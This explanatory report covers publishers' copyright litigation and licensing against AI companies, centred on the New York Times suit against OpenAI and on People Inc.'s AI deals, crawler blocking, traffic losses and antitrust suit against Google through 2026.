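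The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, according to PPC Land. Many reached OpenAI through general collections of web pages. But OpenAI also obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles, licensed only for non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. This may be the most useful fact for the publishers about how OpenAI acquired its data, because it matters regardless of what the law allows anyone to copy from the open web.

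On 4 September 2026 the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are not in dispute. The publishers are asking for it only on articles with a very close match in the defendants' data, and a jury would decide the rest. For a Times article to qualify, 80 percent of its three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words.

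OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues, as AI companies did in 2023, that training had a different purpose from journalism. It also stresses that news is factual. Some of the articles in the suit are little more than data, such as sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics.

The evidence on copying in ChatGPT's answers favours OpenAI. In addition to the 20 million chat logs, the publishers' experts ran more than 250 million prompts, some on models the public cannot use. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles and, on average, less than 4.4 percent of each of those articles' text. These figures make it hard to argue that people use ChatGPT as a free archive of the Times. They are little help in judging whether its answers replace visits to the paper's site.

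Each side has evidence on that question, but they measured different things. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, tracked individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI also points to the Times's rising revenue and its more than 12 million subscribers. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's own records, readers of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the Times and Daily News sites 83 to 93 percent less often than users of its Bing search engine. Total visits may not have fallen despite the lower click rate, since some people may use Copilot for questions they would never have taken to a newspaper, and the Times could have suffered losses even as its subscription business grew. The publishers argue that the defendants must prove there was no harm.

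Internal messages that became public in September helped the publishers more. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, had written that its products were "largely substitutive" and that publishers faced an "existential threat". Alan Chapell, a privacy and technology consultant, thought that this "likely eviscerates the fair use defense" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). Another lawyer called the documents damaging but not decisive. The second view seems more likely to be right, because Turley was writing about the products' effect on publishers' business, which a chatbot can damage without infringing copyright. OpenAI cites an earlier ruling in which Stein held that sharing only facts and ideas with an article is not infringement.

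Copyright's limits matter less for Browse, the ChatGPT feature that searches the web, because it may copy a page before answering. OpenAI contends that taking facts from those pages is also fair use, and that over 96 percent of the alleged Browse copies involve only short snippets from Bing. It also argues that publishers gave implied permission by not blocking its browsing agent, which it announced in March 2023 would obey robots.txt, the file websites use to turn away crawlers. Times employees discussed this on 1 April, nine days before Diller's first speech, but the paper did not fully block the agent until April 2024. It had already sued OpenAI by then, so the delay is weak evidence of consent. The argument would also excuse only the copies Browse made before a publisher blocked it.

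For now, the publishers are seeking judgment on fetched pages and answers only against Microsoft. They are waiting to seek it against OpenAI until Judge Stein decides a motion to sanction OpenAI. OpenAI has asked him to rule on Browse anyway.

The federal government sided with OpenAI the day before the motions, telling Judge Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 supporting briefs, including the government's. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which had asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia thinks that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers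 probably is not. This is close to the distinction the Copyright Office drew in 2025, and it looks like the most plausible middle course for a judge.

The publishers also want Stein to rule that damages should be calculated per article instead of per newspaper issue. Copyright law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work. If every Times article in the suit qualified, the minimum would be about $4.5 billion. If each day's paper counted as one work, it would be closer to $27 million.

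### How a news publisher's case differs from an author's

News publishers have better evidence of substitution than the writers who sued in *Kadrey* had. A reader who learns the result of an election from a chatbot may have no reason to open a newspaper, whereas a summary of a thriller rarely satisfies someone who wanted to read it. Chhabria suggested that news might be especially vulnerable to indirect competition, and the publishers quote him. They have also tried to supply the evidence that the writers lacked. They calculate that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 to generate at OpenAI's published prices, and they describe a company with four employees that runs 200 AI-written publications. This establishes that flooding the market is cheap, but the publishers would still have to connect such sites to lost readers or revenue.

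Existing licensing deals also help publishers, because they make it harder to argue that no market exists for AI use of news. These deals would carry a lot of weight under Bibas's reasoning, but training deals would carry little under Alsup's or Chhabria's. Deals to display current articles raise a different question.

Authors have the stronger case in other respects too. Much of the Times's material is factual, and the paper published two-thirds of the articles in its suit before 1981. ChatGPT is unlikely to be taking many readers from those. Anthropic also paid $1.5 billion because it had used pirate libraries, and publishers who put their articles on the open web cannot easily claim the same kind of piracy. The nearest equivalent would be proof that an AI company deliberately got around paywalls. Abu-Fadel describes this as a more serious problem for OpenAI because a separate law forbids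 some kinds of circumvention.

### The Copyright Office report

Diller expected lawsuits to lead to legislation. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published a "pre-publication" version of its report on AI training in May 2025. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It said that making commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing content goes beyond established fair use, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally. The report does not bind courts. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared.

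The Office accepted the theory of market dilution about six weeks before Chhabria did, while acknowledging that this was "uncharted territory". Fair-use advocates attacked that part of the report in particular. They argue that copyright has always allowed people to learn from existing works and then compete with them, so new articles that copy no protected expression should not count as harm, however many there are. The objection is serious, and Rijo notes that several of the briefs supporting OpenAI also criticise dilution. The Office relies on the statute, which refers to any effect on the market for a work, and on the speed and scale of machine writing.

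Even so, the report did not recommend what Diller wanted. The Office thought fair use law did not need amending for AI and that the government should let voluntary licensing develop. It suggested considering collective licences only where the licensing market failed.

### Congress

On 16 July 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books. He called the practice the largest theft of intellectual property in American history. The novelist David Baldacci said ChatGPT had produced a plot that seemed to draw on his books. Edward Lee, a law professor who later filed one of the briefs supporting OpenAI, was more sympathetic to fair use. The hearing did little to address Diller's complaint, which was about publishers and web pages.

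Several proposals followed:

- Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act that month. It would let people sue companies that train on their copyrighted work without express consent. This would give publishers much of what Diller wanted by creating a new claim, without rewriting fair use.
- The TRAIN Act, from Senator Peter Welch, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work. It would not require payment.
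- Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft in March 2026 that would declare unauthorised training not to be fair use. Of the three, it comes closest to Diller's demand.

The White House took a different position that same month, saying it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful but that the courts should decide. It also asked Congress to consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, which would have removed one of the obstacles to Diller's coalition in 2023.

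None of these proposals has become law, and the bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

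## What Diller's own company did

Diller's company signed contracts with AI companies while The New York Times and others took the fair use question to court. Dotdash Meredith licensed its content to OpenAI in May 2024, less than ten months after Diller said on CBS that he would sue, and it later made agreements with Microsoft and Meta. There is no public sign that IAC or People Inc. has ever sued an AI developer for copyright infringement. The company has a large lawsuit against Google, but it is about advertising technology.

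### The OpenAI licence

Dotdash Meredith (2024) announced the deal on 7 May. OpenAI could use the publisher's past and future articles to improve its models, and it would show the publisher's content in relevant ChatGPT answers, with attribution and links. Diller had told publishers to refuse roughly these uses until there was a way to be paid for them. Besides money, Dotdash Meredith got OpenAI's help with new products for readers and with D/Cipher, the publisher's system for choosing advertisements based on a page's subject instead of tracking readers. Neil Vogel, the publisher's chief executive, praised OpenAI's "great work" on paying and crediting publishers.

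The announcement gave no price, but IAC (2024) soon reported that the publisher's licensing and other revenue had risen from $24.4 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $28.5 million in the same quarter of 2024. On IAC's (2024) call with investors the next day, its chief financial officer, Christopher Halpin, said OpenAI's payments had a fixed part, which the company was already recording, and a variable part, which it would calculate later. OpenAI accounted for most of the $4.1 million increase, and he called that figure a good proxy for what the company was recording each quarter.

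Four such quarters make $16.4 million, which is where the figure of at least $16 million a year comes from. Adweek reported that figure first, according to heise online's *OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith more than 16 million for data*. The words "at least" allow for the variable part. The fixed part alone could be slightly under $16 million, because Apple News+ also contributed to the increase.

The fixed fee was small for a company of that size. The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, put it at about 1 percent of the publisher's expected 2024 revenue of more than $1.5 billion. Based on IAC's figures for the quarter, it was 0.9 percent. The company later counted 1.25 million articles online, so the fee comes to about $13 per article per year. But Nielsen pointed out that such a fee is mostly profit, since the publisher was producing the articles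 anyway.

The help with advertising may turn out to be worth more than the licence fee. Joey Levin, then IAC's chief executive, said on the same call that OpenAI's technology had let D/Cipher classify about 30 million more web pages on other companies' sites, where Dotdash Meredith could then sell advertisements. In early 2026 Vogel expected this extended service to add 2 to 3 percent to revenue that year, according to AdExchanger's *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?*. On annual revenue of around $1.7 billion, that would be at least $34 million. This amount is not directly comparable to the fee, because the company has to pay other sites for the advertising space and only some of the growth would be due to OpenAI.

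### Diller and Sam Altman

Diller was on friendly terms with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, even though he was threatening the company. In May 2023, when both men were Expedia directors, Diller said of Altman, "You couldn't make up a better steward", according to Time. He also believed that Altman would "pull the plug" if the technology became dangerous.

Diller still vouched for Altman three years later. At a Wall Street Journal conference in May 2026, he was asked whether people should trust Altman, whom some former colleagues and board members have accused of deceiving them. Diller called him "a decent person with good values", but said that trust might be irrelevant because AI's own developers were surprised by what was happening. AIChief's *Barry Diller trusts Sam Altman. But 'trust is irrelevant' as AGI nears*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, also quotes him as saying that he was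 not invested in AI.

Diller's friendship with Altman is a reason to discount his praise a little, but it isn't evidence of why Dotdash Meredith signed with OpenAI. Nothing public connects the friendship to the deal, the two men openly disagreed about fair use, and OpenAI was making similar deals with Axel Springer and News Corp, Diller's partners from 2023. News Corp's deal was reportedly worth considerably more, at $250 million over five years, though that figure is unconfirmed.

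### Microsoft, Meta and blocked crawlers

On the November 2024 call, Levin said the company had received several term sheets from other AI companies but had not closed another deal of any size. He said some AI companies respected intellectual property, while others "might need some assistance on getting there".

The next deal came in November 2025, when People Inc. (formerly Dotdash Meredith) joined a marketplace in which Microsoft's Copilot was to be the first buyer. Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025) reports that Vogel called this an "a la carte" arrangement, in which an AI company pays for the content it uses, and contrasted it with OpenAI's "all you can eat" deal. People Inc. also reached an agreement with Meta around the same time, which Quartr's *People Incorporated (PPLI) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) lists with that quarter's results. Tobitt's *Beyond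 websites* (2026) reports that Vogel put Meta in the same category as OpenAI.

Under a flat fee, the publisher knows what it will earn but gets no more if chatbots come to rely heavily on its recipes. Payment per use could bring in much more or very little, and the publisher has to trust the AI company's count of uses. Vogel said he was happy with either model as long as AI companies respected the content and paid for it.

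People Inc. blocks most AI crawlers through the internet company Cloudflare to force AI companies to buy licences, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft deal signals pay-per-use path for AI access to People Inc. content*. This is stronger than robots.txt, because Cloudflare can refuse to send a crawler the page. Vogel told investors in May 2026 that since the blocking began, the company had had "very productive discussions" with all kinds of AI companies except Google. He has an interest in describing the market as lively. Still, People Inc. seems to have got some results without a coalition or a copyright suit by refusing access and then negotiating, as Diller had recommended in 2023.

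### Why the company has not blocked Google

Vogel told a Fortune conference in September 2025 that OpenAI was "a good guy" and that "the worst guy is Google". Roberts (2025) explained in *Google's AI is the 'worst' for stealing content, says People CEO* that Google uses the same crawler for its AI answers and its search results. A publisher that blocks the crawler therefore also disappears from Google Search. Google declined to comment on Vogel's remarks.

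In July 2026 Vogel said that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table", but in August he told investors that the company was "clearly not turning this off now". Tobitt (2026) reports in *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* that Google still supplied about 21 percent of traffic to the 19 main brands, down from roughly two-thirds at its peak, and that 57 percent of digital revenue depended on website visits. If a visit from Google earns as much as any other, blocking Google would have put about $35 million a quarter at risk, or 12 percent of digital revenue. The company would have lost that money immediately, in the hope that Google would later agree to pay.

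Britain's competition authority has told Google to separate its search and AI crawlers, and Google is testing how to do so, but American publishers cannot yet block the AI crawler without also blocking the search crawler. *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 both companies said they would honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. This may not help People Inc. much, because refusing training does not by itself keep an article out of AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above Google's search results. Rijo also cites a study that found a click-through rate of only 0.9 percent for these answers.

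In November 2024, Levin said that if AI companies used IAC's content without sending it readers or compensating it in some other way, "we are going to have to protect our intellectual property". At the time, AI Overviews appeared on about 20 percent of queries and had a minimal effect on Dotdash Meredith's traffic. By the third quarter of 2026, the company put that figure at 82 percent and blamed AI search for most of its lost visits. Google seems close to meeting Levin's condition, since it still sends some readers but far fewer. One difficulty for a copyright suit is that a short answer may take only facts from an article, which copyright doesn't protect. People Inc. already had a stronger claim against Google on other grounds.

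### The suit over advertising technology

People Inc.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief*, filed in New York on 29 August 2025, concerns the auctions that sell advertising space when a reader opens a web page, and does not contain a copyright claim. A program called an ad server offers the space for sale, several exchanges collect bids from advertisers, and the server chooses the winner. According to the complaint, Google's ad server has more than 90 percent of its market, and its exchange has more than 60 percent of its own.

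People Inc. alleges that Google tied the two products so that publishers could not practically reach millions of advertisers without using its server. It also alleges that Google then used inside information from the server to help its own exchange win ad space at lower prices. Four of the seven counts allege monopoly, attempted monopoly or unlawful tying. The other three allege deceptive practices, fraud and unjust enrichment.

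Much of this has already been argued in a case brought by the federal government and 17 states. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in that case that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and that this had substantially harmed its publisher customers. AdMonsters' *Inside People Inc.’s (Dotdash Meredith) Antitrust Lawsuit Against Google* describes People Inc.'s suit as the first by a major publisher after that ruling. Vox Media, which had also taken part in the 2023 coalition talks, filed a similar suit, according to PPC Land's *Vox Media becomes latest major publisher to sue Google* (2026).

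The company expected to spend $15 million on the case in 2026, almost as much as OpenAI's fixed fee for a year, and to finish it in the first half of 2027. It is seeking hundreds of millions of dollars. Vogel called the spending an investment, since a court had already found that Google had broken the law. No American publisher had an equivalent ruling on chatbots and news. Even a complete victory would compensate People Inc. only for the low prices its advertising space sold for, and would not require Google to pay for using its articles in AI Overviews.

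### What happened to traffic and revenue

In 2023 Diller predicted that AI would be "even more destructive" to publishers than the free internet had been, unless they held out for payment. The table compares People Inc.'s third quarters since then. The first two columns come from IAC's reports, and the last from results summarised in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026).

| Third quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
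|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to main sites (billions) | 2.02 | 2.30 | 2.17 | 1.61 |
| Digital revenue ($ millions) | 212.1 | 246.4 | 283.2 | 288.5 |
| Licensing revenue ($ millions) | 24.4 | 28.5 | 35.4 | 52.7 |
| Licensing as a share of digital revenue | 12% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The 2025 digital revenue is the figure the company used for comparison in 2026. The company originally reported $269.0 million for 2025, so growth from 2024 to 2025 looks larger here than it did at the time. The 2025 licensing figure is calculated from the 49 percent growth reported a year later.

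Diller was right about the traffic. Visits to People Inc.'s main sites fell 26 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and by early 2026 visits from Google had fallen 63 percent in two years. Ziff Davis, another large digital publisher, also lost Google traffic, with referrals down 37 percent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*.

People Inc., at least, was not ruined. Its digital revenue grew for 12 quarters in a row, partly because advertisers paid more for each visit. In the second quarter of 2026, visits to its main brands fell 22 percent, but revenue from visits fell only 1 percent. Making up for lost visits this way became harder, and digital advertising revenue fell 8 percent in the third quarter. Total revenue also fell 5 percent because of the decline of print, which AI may have had little to do with, and the company was cutting 195 jobs.

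Licensing more than made up for the lost digital advertising, but only part of the licensing revenue came from AI companies. The $52.7 million includes Apple News and other partners, and the publisher was already earning $24.4 million a quarter from licensing before it signed with OpenAI. If all the growth since 2023 had come from AI companies, they would be paying about $28 million a quarter, or 10 percent of digital revenue. The real figure is probably lower, because revenue from Apple News and other partners was growing too.

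This is still too much money to call "probably meaningless", as Diller had called the Associated Press's deal with OpenAI. He seems to have underestimated what a large publisher could get by negotiating alone. His other objection, that single deals would not solve the industry's problem, looks stronger. People Inc. has contracts with three of the biggest AI developers but still gets nothing for AI Overviews, which have hurt its traffic most.

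Diller now sounds much less worried. In November 2025 he told investors that the fear that AI had killed content was "a giant overreaction", according to the transcript in Fintool's *IAC* (2025). In 2023 he had told CBS that Google wanted a solution for publishers, but in May 2026 he compared publishers to "serfs" working Google's land. He said that his own company had escaped and no longer had to "get into endless conversations with the monopolist".

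The claim of independence was premature. Google still supplied a quarter of visits to the main sites when he made it, and three months later Vogel was explaining why the company could not afford to block Google. People Inc. has also been slow to apply the lesson about paywalls that Diller drew in 2023. All its online articles were free in August 2025, and it waited until 2026 to introduce a paid membership for Southern Living and plan paid versions of its recipe app and of People.

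### Suing, signing and acting together in 2026

By June 2026, publishers had brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI and about six against the AI search company Perplexity (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). USA Today Co. sued OpenAI in October. Publishers that sued may still win a ruling that helps the whole industry, but they have to pay lawyers for years before they know whether they will get anything. Publishers that signed deals have been earning money in the meantime. News Corp added a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, and Reach, which owns the British newspapers the Mirror and the Express, agreed to a deal in which Amazon pays by use.

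A publisher can also do both, as the Brazilian newspaper Folha did when it sued OpenAI and then settled by signing a commercial agreement. That is close to how Levin, in 2023, expected the dispute between publishers and AI companies to end. Google has made AI agreements with publishers since December 2025, but it describes them as extensions of existing partnerships and does not mention licensing.

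The collective efforts of 2026 are more modest than Diller's plan and have attracted more members. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) in February. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. The New York Times, which had stayed out of the 2023 group, is a member.

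SPUR does not sell licences, and its members still negotiate their own deals. This probably makes joining easier, because publishers do not have to agree on a price or give up existing contracts. Its first standard describes how AI companies can record each time they retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or show it to a reader, and send those records to the publisher. Publishers need such records to be paid by use, but SPUR cannot make AI companies keep them.

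A separate organisation, RSL, is trying to sell licences collectively. The podcaster Rob Kelly compares it to ASCAP, the American society that collects royalties for songwriters, and lists Reddit and the Associated Press among its backers. Its approach is closer to what Diller proposed in 2023, but a collective licence is worth little unless AI companies need the content enough to buy it or lose in court on fair use.
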